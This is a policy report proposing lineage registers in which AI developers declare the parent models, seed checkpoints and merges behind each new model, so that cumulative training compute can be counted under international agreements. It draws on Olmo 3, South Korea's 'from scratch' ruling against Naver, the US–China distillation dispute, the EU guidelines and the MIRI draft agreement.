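# Declaring Which Models a Model Was Built From: Lineage Registers as a Reporting Tool for AI Agreements

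## How models are built from other models, and why an agreement would ask

A lineage register would be an official database in which AI developers declare which older models went into each new one. The idea is part of a wider effort to design international agreements that limit or monitor the training of powerful AI. Most of these designs measure training by the amount of computation it takes. Developers often start a new model from an old one or merge several models into one, so the computation behind a finished model may be spread across many training runs and several companies. A limit on each run, which is the natural way to write the rule, could miss some of that computation. Inspectors could use the declarations in a register to add up the total.

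### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to text. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and anyone who has a checkpoint can continue training from it. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, the larger of which has 32 billion weights. It is a convenient example because its developers published nearly everything about it, including all of its checkpoints (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

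Training usually comes in stages. In pre-training, a model starts from random weights and learns from a large body of general text. The larger Olmo 3 used 5.5 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. A much shorter stage, now called mid-training, continues on text that developers have picked to strengthen particular skills. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code and question answering. Fine-tuning then adapts the resulting base model to a job. Developers also use the looser term post-training for everything that comes after the base model. Ettinger and colleagues turned one base model into Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which replies briefly and directly. The base model took about 47 days of computing, and turning it into Think took about nine. Anyone who downloads the base model avoids repeating the 47 days,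 which is a large part of why people reuse models.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain to developers what the EU's AI Act asks of them. For large language models of the ordinary dense kind, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, the European Commission approximates training compute as

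C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Pre-training the larger Olmo 3 therefore took about 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or roughly 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP (10^24 is a 1 with 24 zeros behind it). A mid-training run over 100 billion tokens comes to about 1.9 × 10^22, some 55 times less.

### Merging and distillation

Developers can also make a model by merging two or more finished ones, which means combining their weights arithmetically with little or no further training. The simplest merge is an average. If one fine-tuned copy of a two-weight model holds (2, 6) and another holds (4, 10), the merged model holds (3, 8). A real merge does the same for billions of weights. The merged model is no larger than either parent and takes no more computing power to run. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes this as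 the advantage over keeping several models and pooling their answers. The developers of the larger Olmo 3 ran mid-training twice in parallel and merged the results, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) later used the same recipe.

The checkpoint from which parallel runs start is their seed checkpoint. *KALAVAI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a coordinator hands the same base checkpoint to many contributors, who then train alone, on their own machines and their own data. The seed is the only thing they have in common. (*KALAVAI* does not average the results. It joins them with a router, a small extra network, and every contributor's model has to run each time someone uses the whole.)

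Averaging usually needs a common seed, because the order of a network's internal units is arbitrary. Suppose that in one model the first weight deals with dates and the second with prices, and the values are (2, 8). Another laboratory starts from scratch and ends up with the same skills the other way round, (8, 2). Both models work. Their average, (5, 5), does neither job. By Song and Zheng's count, a network with h hidden layers of n units each has (n!)^h equivalent arrangements, so a single layer of ten units already has more than 3.6 million. Copies of one checkpoint keep the arrangement that the checkpoint had. They also tend to stay close together, and closeness limits the damage. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two trained models and "loss" is the measure of their error, then

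loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (c / 8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where c stands for how sharply the loss can curve. Halve the distance between the models and the worst case shrinks to a quarter.

A register could not assume, though, that the parents of a merge share a seed. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, merged independently trained models by averaging their weights. They first re-expressed each model's weights so that the two lined up, without changing what either model does. At 160 million weights the merged model lost almost nothing, and with billions of weights the losses were small.

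Distillation passes on a model's behaviour without copying its weights. A developer has a large "teacher" model produce answers and trains a smaller "student" on them. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law-firm note by Harned, gives the example of a company that uses more than 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher, then produces a student nearly as good with less than that. A developer can also distil another company's model without its consent or even its knowledge. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission of the US Congress, has an entry for "adversarial distillation attack", the American laboratories' term for copying a model by querying it repeatedly.

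### What a compute threshold does

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which developers must report, apply for a licence, accept monitoring or stop, depending on the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which give figures. Their outright bans start at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and any lighter tier of licensing or monitoring starts at 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act, which is already law, also uses a threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models, and it then classifies the model as having systemic risk.

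Governments care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, so compute serves as a rough proxy. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that developers can estimate compute from the design and the amount of data before training starts, and that they have their own reasons to do so carefully because large runs are expensive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say only that the size of a pre-training run is "sometimes" a proxy for risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) also records a dispute over whether to count only pre-training compute or to add the compute used for later improvement and for running the model.

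### What a run-by-run rule leaves out

Suppose an agreement's only rule is that no training run may exceed 10^24 FLOP. (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) uses this figure in its draft agreement, which also sets a lower cap on post-training.) A developer pre-trains a seed checkpoint with 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Four teams each train a copy further with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and someone averages the weights of the four resulting models. All five runs stay within the limit, and the averaging takes almost no compute. Yet the finished model took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP to produce, counting the seed once, or nearly three times what the rule permits in a single run.

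A developer can also get around a per-run compute limit without merging models. It can train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, save a checkpoint, and later start a new run of the same size from that checkpoint. Unless another provision counts the runs together, both are permitted, even though the final model took 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Olmo 3 shows how much compute a single training run's file can leave out, even when nobody is hiding anything. An inspector who had the file on only one of the two mid-training runs would count 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2 percent of the about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP that went into the merged checkpoint.

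These totals matter more if merging preserves most of the value of the compute that went into the source models, as it seems to in mid-training. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) started several mid-training branches from one pre-trained checkpoint, each with a small change to the recipe, such as the order of the data or the learning rate. They averaged the best few checkpoints within each branch and then averaged the branches. At an equal token budget, the merged model beat the best average from any single run. Its lead grew as they added branches and remained after fine-tuning. A single run levelled off as they extended it and eventually got worse, so past that point branching and merging was the better use of additional compute.

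That is good evidence for mid-training but not for pre-training, which Huang and colleagues did not split. Merging was also easier in their study because all the branches drew on the same kind of data, and the researchers admitted only those whose training loss stayed within 1 percent of the baseline. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that simple merging methods fail once models have moved far apart, as they do after mid-training on different subjects. *FlexOlmo* (2025) reports the same problem with specialist models trained separately from one seed, which its developers avoided by freezing the parts that the specialists shared. So the 2.9 × 10^24 in the imaginary case is probably best read as an upper bound, since a single run of that size might well produce a stronger model.

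Ordinary development is enough to create the gap, but a developer could also divide the work on purpose to avoid oversight. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) call this compute structuring in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*.

Drafters can write the rule to count compute used to build earlier models. Under the EU guidelines, developers checking whether a model crosses the systemic-risk line should include the compute behind any weights they merged or started from, though they may leave out the compute used to train a distillation teacher. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. A rule of this kind closes the gap in the text, but applying it requires somebody to know what the model's ancestors were.

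### The proposal and the argument for it

Under the proposal, developers would declare the seed checkpoint a run starts from, the parent models whose weights, components or outputs a new model uses, and any merges they plan. Planned merges are included because each branch looks small while it is training, and the compute has already been used by the time the merged model exists. The register's staff could use the declarations to trace a model's lineage, meaning its parents, their parents and so on, and work out its cumulative compute, counting each ancestor once.

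No published agreement text seems to set out such a duty in full, but its parts exist separately. Scher and colleagues' draft would have governments report large training runs before they begin, the EU has its counting rule, and many developers already name a base model when they publish on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. The argument that these parts would work together has five premises.

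1. **Ancestry matters to the rule.** If an agreement limits compute because compute tracks capability, it has reason to count the compute a model inherits. An agreement that only limited the number of chips a country may own would have little use for family trees.

2. **Developers can state it.** Whoever starts a run from a checkpoint has to load a particular file, and can say which. Saying where that file came from, two or three owners back, is harder.

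3. **Declarations will be nearly complete.** "Nearly" has to be strict, because compute is so unevenly spread. Leave the pre-trained checkpoint out of Olmo 3's tree and more than 95 percent of the merged model's compute disappears with it.

4. **False declarations can be detected.** Inspectors would compare a new model's weights with those of its declared parent. An omission is a harder target than a lie, since it gives them no named model to compare with.

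5. **The cost to lawful reuse is tolerable.** Most people who fine-tune or merge models are nowhere near any threshold, and a duty that drove them off would do harm for little gain.

Some of the five premises matter more than others. Good detection could at least partly make up for incomplete declarations, and exemptions for small models could lower the cost of reporting. But if inherited compute adds little to what a model can do, the register would be of little use, and nothing else could make up for that. The following sections test each premise against the evidence, beginning with what should count as a parent.

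## What counts as a parent model

Developers reuse one another's models in many ways, only some of which involve copying weights. Which ones belong in a register depends on the purpose of the agreement. To enforce a limit on compute, officials need to know which models incorporate computation done for earlier ones. To keep track of dangerous capabilities, they need to know which models could have passed on a skill, whether or not anyone copied weights. To assign responsibility when somebody finds a planted flaw in a popular model or a developer breaks a model's licence, they need to find the models built from that model and who is responsible for them. The table shows which kinds of reuse each purpose gives drafters a reason to ask about.

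| What the developer does | What the new model receives | Compute | Capability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a whole model further | All the weights, as a starting point | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trains an adapter (a small add-on) | All the weights, unchanged | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quantizes a model (rounds its weights) | All the weights, less precisely | As a copy | Yes | Yes |
| Prunes or enlarges a model | Most or all of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
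| Merges models | A blend of weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Averages checkpoints from one run | A blend of one run's weights | No | No | No |
| Reuses one component | Some of the weights | In part | Depends on the component | Yes |
| Distils a model | Behaviour | Disputed | Yes | Disputed |
| Trains on text another model wrote | Some knowledge or style | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Copies architecture or code | Design | No | Slightly | Licence only |

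### Copying a whole model

The simplest case is further training. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a medical model built from a small version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that processes text and images. The developers trained it on 100,000 synthetic examples of reasoning and 500,000 follow-up questions and answers. Qwen is clearly the parent. It would be less clear if they had trained for so long that the starting model hardly mattered. For example, a company might take a checkpoint trained on 1 trillion tokens and train it on 20 trillion more. The parent then accounts for about 5 percent of the compute, and drafters who only wanted to limit compute could reasonably ignore it. But the parent's licence may still apply, and a flaw planted in the parent might survive the extra training.

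An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. In a common design, the working model replaces a large block of weights W with W + BA, where B and A are thin blocks multiplied together. If W measures 5,120 by 5,120, it has about 26 million entries. If B measures 5,120 by 16 and A measures 16 by 5,120, they have about 164,000 entries between them, or 0.6 percent as many. Developers often publish the adapter by itself, in a file that contains none of the parent's weights but is unusable without them. A register should therefore record which weights a model needs to run, not just which weights are in the file.

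Quantization rounds each weight so that it takes up less memory, as in rounding 0.137 to 0.14. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. NVIDIA released *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Listing these as three models would fill a register with duplicates, so one entry with three files seems enough. Quantized copies made by outsiders are harder to register, because the original developer may not know about them.

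Pruning a model removes weights or whole layers, and some training usually follows to repair the damage. Enlarging a model adds weights. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes how the South Korean company Naver started with a text model and added entries for images and sound to its vocabulary. Naver first trained only the new entries, on 302 billion tokens, and then the whole model, on another 2.3 trillion. The text model is still a parent, even though the new model has a different shape and may have received most of its training after the enlargement.

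Developers can merge models in unequal proportions, such as 99 percent of one and 1 percent of another, and a merge can also involve subtraction. If A and B are fine-tuned copies of the same base model, A − ½(B − base) moves A away from whatever B learned, which developers can use to weaken an unwanted behavior. B affects the result, but it would be odd to say that the new model inherited B's compute. The register could have developers list every model in the formula and its multiplier, leaving officials to interpret them.

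Averaging several checkpoints from one run would not need a declaration, although it is arithmetically a merge. The compute behind the last checkpoint already includes the compute behind the others. In the *Trajectory Soup* experiments, only the averaging across branches combined compute from separate runs, so only that step would need a declaration.

### Reusing one component

Models that handle images usually have a vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into numbers the language model can process. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Alibaba built Qwen2.5-VL from an encoder, a small connecting network and a language model that began as Qwen 2.5. Alibaba first trained the encoder to match pictures with text. It then trained all three parts together on questions about images, and later on long videos. Someone who reuses only the encoder therefore also benefits from training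 that involved the language model, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of Qwen's compute to count toward the encoder.

Borrowing an encoder is common. *Training a Vision Language Model as Smartphone Assistant* (2024) records that Alibaba's first Qwen-VL started with encoder weights from OpenCLIP, an open project. Naver's 8B Omni has an audio encoder that began as OpenAI's Whisper, an image tokenizer that began as SigLIP 2, and an audio tokenizer built on a speech-recognition model. The tokenizers in this model turn pictures or sound into units that the language model can predict. A full declaration for 8B Omni, a fairly small model, would have to list several borrowed parts and the parent of each.

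### South Korea's "from scratch" rule

South Korea's government has already had to decide whether borrowed components disqualify a model as a company's own. Its Ministry of Science and ICT runs the Independent AI Foundation Model project, a competition that gives teams chips, data and money for engineers to build a Korean model with 95 percent of the performance of the world's best. According to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*, the ministry required a domestic model for which the team did everything from design to pre-training, so a fine-tuned foreign model would not qualify. This requirement was usually called "from scratch", although some in the industry pointed out that the guidelines did not explicitly rule out external components, as the news agency AJP reported in *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of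 open-source components* (2026).

Naver Cloud, one of the five teams in the first round, released two models on 29 December 2025 (NAVER, 2025). They were the 8B Omni and a larger reasoning model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, which also accepts images. Outsiders soon compared the larger model's vision encoder with the one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and found a cosine similarity of 99.5 percent, AJP reported. (Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and identical lists score 100 percent.) Naver acknowledged that it had used Alibaba's encoder, including its weights.

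Naver's main defence, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, was that it could later replace the encoder with its own. It called the encoder a kind of tool that works with the foundation model, and compared the language model to a brain and the encoder to an optic nerve. It said it already had its own vision technology but chose Alibaba's because a standard, proven part would make the whole more stable. Critics replied that an encoder also picks out which visual details matter, and so does part of the brain's work. Naver also told Digital Today that its main entry was the 8B Omni, not the disputed 32B model.

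The two sides would have had trouble agreeing even on the size of the borrowed part. Industry sources told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder made up about 12 percent of the 32B model's weights. That looks too high, because *HyperCLOVAX SEED Text Think 32B hf*, which describes a text-only version made by removing the encoder, puts the encoder at about 600 million weights, which would be less than 2 percent.

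On 15 January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver, although the company was among the top four on combined scores and the original plan was to keep four, according to AJP's *LG, SK, Upstage shortlisted for Korea's sovereign AI model* (2026). The ministry had assessed originality on technical, policy and ethical grounds, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The technical requirement was to train newly initialised weights, and Naver failed it. The policy question was whether a foreign licence could restrict the model, and the ethical question was whether the team had been open about its use of others' work. Naver accepted the decision and declined to apply again.

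Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister who announced the result, explained it in a question-and-answer session published in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He said that using external encoders was common, but that Naver had used the weights "as-is", frozen, without training them further. He said teams should do the training themselves instead of "free-riding on someone else's training experience". Yet he also told reporters, according to The Korea Times, that a team using an open model should "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with its own data. These are different rules, because Naver could have met a ban on frozen weights by training Alibaba's encoder a little more, but no amount of further training would have met a requirement to reset them.

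The difference matters because Naver's published accounts do not fit the first explanation well. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) states that the vision encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training" so that it can learn Korean sights and lettering. The 99.5 percent figure is at least consistent with that, since an unchanged copy should score 100. Naver also trained the 8B Omni's vision encoder, after freezing it for the first stage, but kept the audio encoder frozen throughout. Ryu said that Naver admitted in its technical report to using existing weights unchanged for its video and audio encoders. He may have meant a different document, or mainly the audio encoder. In both reports, Naver says only that it adopted the *architecture* of Qwen's vision encoder, so a reader could easily miss that it also used the weights. A declaration form with separate boxes for architecture, weights and further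 training would have settled much of this before the ruling.

Naver had some reason to complain that the standard was unclear. About a week before the decision, a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch" and that no global standard existed. The day before the decision, according to AJP, the ministry still declined to say whether the rule applied. Ryu answered that Naver had asked no questions in advance. Some outsiders thought the result was foreseeable anyway. Choi Byungho of Korea University said the 32B model was unlikely to qualify on a strict reading of the call for proposals. Seong-yeop Lee, a professor at the same university, told Digital Today that the ministry's judgement was predictable given the project's purpose, but that the ministry might need to spell out its criteria. Naver seems to have taken a known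 risk, and the ministry had not told it exactly what the rule allowed.

The ministry then tried to make the rule clearer. Ryu promised scores that would vary with how much of the training a team had done itself. The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?* reported that by June the government had consulted the industry to head off further disputes. In the second round, in August, the expert panel also checked each entry against a minimum standard of independence, according to Seo's *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개* (2026). Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) reports that the contest is still running, with the choice of two finalists due in February 2027.

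NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) describes the replacement for Alibaba's encoder, a vision encoder of about 637 million weights that Naver trained from random values. A new 4-billion-weight model with this encoder beat the 8B Omni on every benchmark that Naver reported. That supports the claim that Naver could replace Alibaba's encoder. However, the new model also had extra training in reasoning, so the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from the encoder.

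### What the Korean rule would miss, and what it would catch

Korea's rule was meant to promote technological independence, and an agreement on compute would treat the same facts differently. By the formula given earlier, the first stage of the 32B model's training, on 6 trillion tokens, took about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An encoder of 600 million weights would have to process some 330 trillion tokens to match that. The borrowed encoder alone would barely change the total. If officials instead added all the compute used to build Qwen2.5-VL, including its language model, the borrowed share could be as large as Naver's own. The ministry's ruling doesn't help officials choose between these counts, because it concerned whether Naver had done the training, not how much training was done.

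A component can influence a model's weights even if it is later removed. The text-only version of Naver's 32B model contains no Qwen encoder, but Naver had trained the language model to work with that encoder, so some of the remaining weights may reflect its output. The developer Kim lists a 4-bit copy of a text-only version on Hugging Face, which adds another step between a user and Alibaba. Naver also trained its new encoder for a while alongside a temporary language model, which it then discarded. The final model contains none of the temporary model's weights, but training with that model helped shape the new encoder.

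A sensible rule for counting compute would probably leave both cases out, unless the discarded part was large. The history is still worth recording for assigning responsibility, even when no borrowed weights remain, because a fault in the removed encoder could have affected the rest of the model.

Copying a design is easier to classify, and it should not make the source model a parent. Two other entrants, Upstage and SK Telecom, faced complaints that they had used Chinese companies' inference code, the software that runs a finished model. Both entrants answered that this code was separate from the model. Ryu treated the criticisms as a matter of proper attribution and let both teams through. (Upstage had also successfully disputed a claim that it had copied weights.) Copying code or architecture can save a developer months of research, but it doesn't transfer any training compute. If borrowing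 a design made the source model a parent, nearly every language model would be related to every other.

Text tokenizers are a borderline case because developers derive them from data. Naver adapted its tokenizer from tiktoken, which OpenAI published, by removing some of the text-splitting rules and adding rules suited to Korean. Building a tokenizer takes far less computation than training a model, and a tokenizer has no capabilities by itself. A register could list it as a licensed component without counting it as a parent.

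Some critics would judge a model's independence by legal control instead of origin. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is the right to modify and run a model independently. Naver's case was fairly strong by that test, because Alibaba had released the 32B version of Qwen2.5-VL under a licence that allows free use and modification. An agreement about responsibility could use a similar test, based on who has the power to change or withdraw a model. That test would not work for an agreement about compute, because a permissive licence does not reduce the computation used to produce the weights.

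### Learning from another model's outputs

Strict distillation trains the student to reproduce the probability that the teacher gives each possible next token. The looser form, training on the teacher's written answers, is hard to separate from the wider use of synthetic data, meaning data that a model produced. For the 32B model, Naver's developers had language models add missing reasoning steps to solved problems, describe figures lost from Korean documents, and rewrite sentences containing personal information. This looks more like editing than an attempt to copy another model's abilities, but training on the resulting text works the same way.

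The developers also fine-tuned a small Qwen model to score Korean documents for quality, and discarded those with low scores. The Qwen model generated none of the training text, but it influenced what the new model learned. If any influence on the data made a model a parent, Qwen would be a parent of Naver's language model as well as of its encoder. A workable definition has to be narrower, and should probably extend no further than models whose outputs the new model trained on.

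The argument for counting teachers is that a student can acquire much of the capability that a compute limit is supposed to control. If the register lists only models whose weights were reused, a student nearly as good as its teacher, like the one in Harned's example, looks like a small model with no notable ancestors. A developer could also keep a parent off the register by distilling it instead of fine-tuning it. This loophole matters for teachers that the limit does not cover, such as models that predate the agreement, are licensed or come from countries outside it. Any other teacher above the limit would already be a violation.

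Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would be a poor remedy. A student with 3 billion weights, trained on 1 trillion tokens, takes about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP to train. If its teacher took 10^26, the combined total is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total is the same whether the student learned from a thousand of the teacher's answers or a billion. The EU avoids this problem by exempting teacher compute. Fine-tuning is different because the new model starts from everything in the parent's weights. Text from the web includes machine-written material, and developers who train on it cannot list all the models that produced it.

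Developers who have permission to train on another model's outputs would have little reason to hide it. SK Telecom (2025), for example, presented A.X K1, its 519-billion-weight model in the Korean contest, as a "Teacher Model" for smaller ones. It is less clear how the contest treats training on a foreign model's outputs. At the January briefing, Ryu answered questions about weights and did not discuss such training.

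Unauthorised distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). China had already told Washington in July to stop politicising technology (China Daily, 2026, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*). On 9 September its commerce ministry called the new accusations groundless and described distillation as "essentially a neutral technical means" that companies everywhere use (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). The ministry said that some American firms had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. It also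 objected to calling distillation an attack (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

The governments disagree about what Chinese firms did and whether it was wrong, but both treat distillation as a way to acquire something useful. The commerce ministry itself said distillation helps models learn more efficiently. This is some support for recording distillation in an agreement about capability, although neither government's position shows how much a student model gains or how many examples it needs.

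A register that both countries could accept would need neutral wording. It could list models that supplied only outputs in a separate category. Companies would give a rough figure for how much of each model's text went into training, and would not have to report amounts below a set minimum. Officials would not add the teacher's compute to the student's, but a powerful teacher would be a reason to test the student. Even then, a Chinese company that had used an American model without permission would be declaring that use to a government that had threatened sanctions. Unless the agreement restricts how governments may use such declarations, the companies with the most to report would have the strongest reason not to report it.

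## What developers would declare, and how training compute is added up

A developer registering a model would declare only the step it carried out itself and the models it started from. The register's staff would then link the declarations to trace the model's whole ancestry. This suits developers, who usually know which file they started from but not its full history.

The form below is a proposal. Its entries are for an imaginary model A, which a developer made by training model S further.

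| Field | Entry for model A |
|---|---|
| Identifier and commitment | Model A, version 1, and the fingerprint of its weight file |
| Seed checkpoint | The last checkpoint of S's pre-training, and its fingerprint |
| Direct parents | Model S, base version |
| Type of relation | All weights, trained further |
| Compute added at this step | 1 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated from chip use |
| Planned merges | Averaging with models B and C |

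### What each field is for

A commitment identifies a model more reliably than a name, because a developer can replace the file behind a name. It is a short string of characters that a standard formula, called a hash function, computes from a file. Altering a single weight produces a completely different string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights, so a developer can register the commitment of a secret model without handing over the model. An inspector who later gains access to the file can run the same formula to check whether it is the file the developer registered. However, commitments don't help inspectors recognise related models. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits, or saving the same weights in another format, produces an unrelated string, so developers would need to list a commitment for every file they distribute.

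In ordinary fine-tuning, the seed and the parent are the same model, and the seed field adds only the checkpoint the run started from. In a merge they differ, because the seed is one step further back than the parents. Both fields need exact versions, since "Olmo 3" could mean the base model, Think or Instruct.

The type of relation would come from a fixed list that includes further training, merging, reuse of a component and distillation. For a merge, the developer would also give each parent's multiplier. (The EU's Model Documentation Form, which the next section covers, already has a space for base models.)

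The compute field covers this step alone. Developers can fill it in with the formula given earlier, C ≈ 6 × P × D, or work from their use of chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the top speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the fraction of that speed they reached. The European Commission's guidelines describe both methods. In one example, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. At half the chips' top speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent.

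### Adding up the steps

To find a model's cumulative compute, the staff would look up its parents, then the parents' parents, and so on until every line ended in a model that started from random weights. They would list each model they met, skip any already on the list, and add up what each step contributed:

cumulative compute of M = sum of c(v) for every v in A(M)

A(M) is the set containing M and all its ancestors, and c(v) is the compute used to make v from its parents. Each model appears in the set only once, even if M descends from it by several routes.

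Suppose training the seed model S took 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Three developers each train a copy of S with a further 10^23 FLOP, and somebody averages the three resulting models into model M.

| Model | Direct parents | Compute added | Cumulative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | None | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^23 |
| A | S | 1 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^23 |
| B | S | 1 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^23 |
| C | S | 1 × 10^23 | 7 × 10^23 |
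| M | A, B and C | Almost none | 9 × 10^23 |

An official who had only the totals for A, B and C might add them and get 2.1 × 10^24, which counts the seed's compute three times. Counting each ancestor once gives 9 × 10^23. If the limit is 10^24, the first method puts M at about twice the limit and the second puts it just below.

The parents' totals don't show which method is right. If three companies had each trained a model from scratch with 7 × 10^23 FLOP, their totals would look the same, but a merge of their models would combine 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Li and Shen's experiments showed that such merges are possible, so the register needs the seed to tell the two cases apart.

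The error also grows with each generation, because adding the parents' totals counts the seed's compute once for every path from the seed to the final model. If developers start with fine-tuned copies of one seed and merge them in pairs for five generations, this method counts the seed's compute 2^5, or 32, times.

A shared seed lowers the total, so a developer close to the limit has a good reason to declare one, and perhaps to invent one. Officials could treat the parents of a merge as unrelated until the declarations, backed if necessary by a comparison of weights, showed a common ancestor. Leaving a parent out entirely can also lower the total, and this default would not address that.

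Even if the sum is done correctly, a 30 percent margin of error means that 9 × 10^23 could be anything from 6.3 × 10^23 to about 1.2 × 10^24, so officials could not be sure that M was within the limit. Developers who wanted to work that close to the limit would need more precise measurements than the EU asks for.

### Parents and merges in the MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed agreement text to test this against is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. They released it in November 2025, and it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

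The draft has three thresholds. A training run of up to 10^22 FLOP (about a week on 16 H100s) needs no report. Governments must report larger runs to an international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, before they begin. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP (two years on the same 16 chips) and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP.

A report has to include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The agency's staff can examine the data under supervision. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats these rules, along with the requirement that American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve the run. The agency can also ask for intermediate checkpoints and the finished model.

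None of the draft's fifteen articles mentions merging or requires developers to declare a model's parents. Yet the limit on post-training can hardly work unless those parents are known. The draft defines post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, including all training of models older than the agreement. A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP is therefore legal, with approval, if it starts from random weights, and illegal if it starts from a finished model. Scher and colleagues intended the lower limit on post-training for models that predate the agreement. By their count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released many of these openly, so governments could not stop people from using them but might be able to stop large modifications.

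Inspectors could often find the parent model by reading the training code, which has to load the starting checkpoint. But they could not tell from the name of a file on a company's server where the weights came from or how much compute was used to train them.

Plain averaging probably falls outside the draft's definition of a training run, because it produces new parameters without optimising anything. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. A developer who tried thousands of multipliers and kept the best-scoring combination would come closer to that definition, since this is a kind of search. Whether averaging counts makes little practical difference, because averaging four models of 32 billion weights each takes about 1.3 × 10^11 operations, about 80 billion times fewer than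 the 10^22 that would require a report.

It matters more whether the FLOP total for a run includes the compute used to train the model's ancestors. The articles apply the limits to each run, but in their commentary Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI", so they may have meant the whole history. In the example above, the agency would receive reports on S, A, B and C, all within the limits, but no report that somebody had combined A, B and C.

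Part of this gap would be easy to close, because the agency can already ask for any additional documents about a run, and those could include a lineage declaration. The draft also restricts research on training methods designed to evade its thresholds. That restriction might cover deliberately splitting a run, but probably not ordinary merging. Merging existing models involves no reportable run, so drafters would have to add a clause to cover it.

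A lineage register could follow the draft's rules for chips. Within 120 days, each government would submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, listing the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Governments would also have to give at least 14 days' notice before transferring chips, and wait for approval. A lineage register would list commitments instead of serial numbers. But unlike a chip, a checkpoint can be copied by anyone who holds it, and the copy has the same commitment as the original. The register could therefore record what developers made from a checkpoint, but not where all the copies were.

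### How the EU counts inherited compute

Unlike the MIRI draft, the EU's guidelines count the compute used to produce merged weights, but the European Commission does not explain how to count a shared seed. The natural reading gives model M a total of 9 × 10^23 FLOP, because S's developer trained the seed only once. A developer who added up three published totals could still believe it had followed the guidelines.

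The European Commission also defines a model more broadly than a lineage register would. It counts everything a company does to a model after its own large pre-training run as part of the same model, though it acknowledges that merging and distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Olmo 3's base model, Think and Instruct would be a single model under this approach, which saves paperwork and works reasonably well when one company is responsible for the whole line. A register would need a separate entry for each, because outsiders can build on any of the three and would inherit a different amount of compute depending on which they chose.

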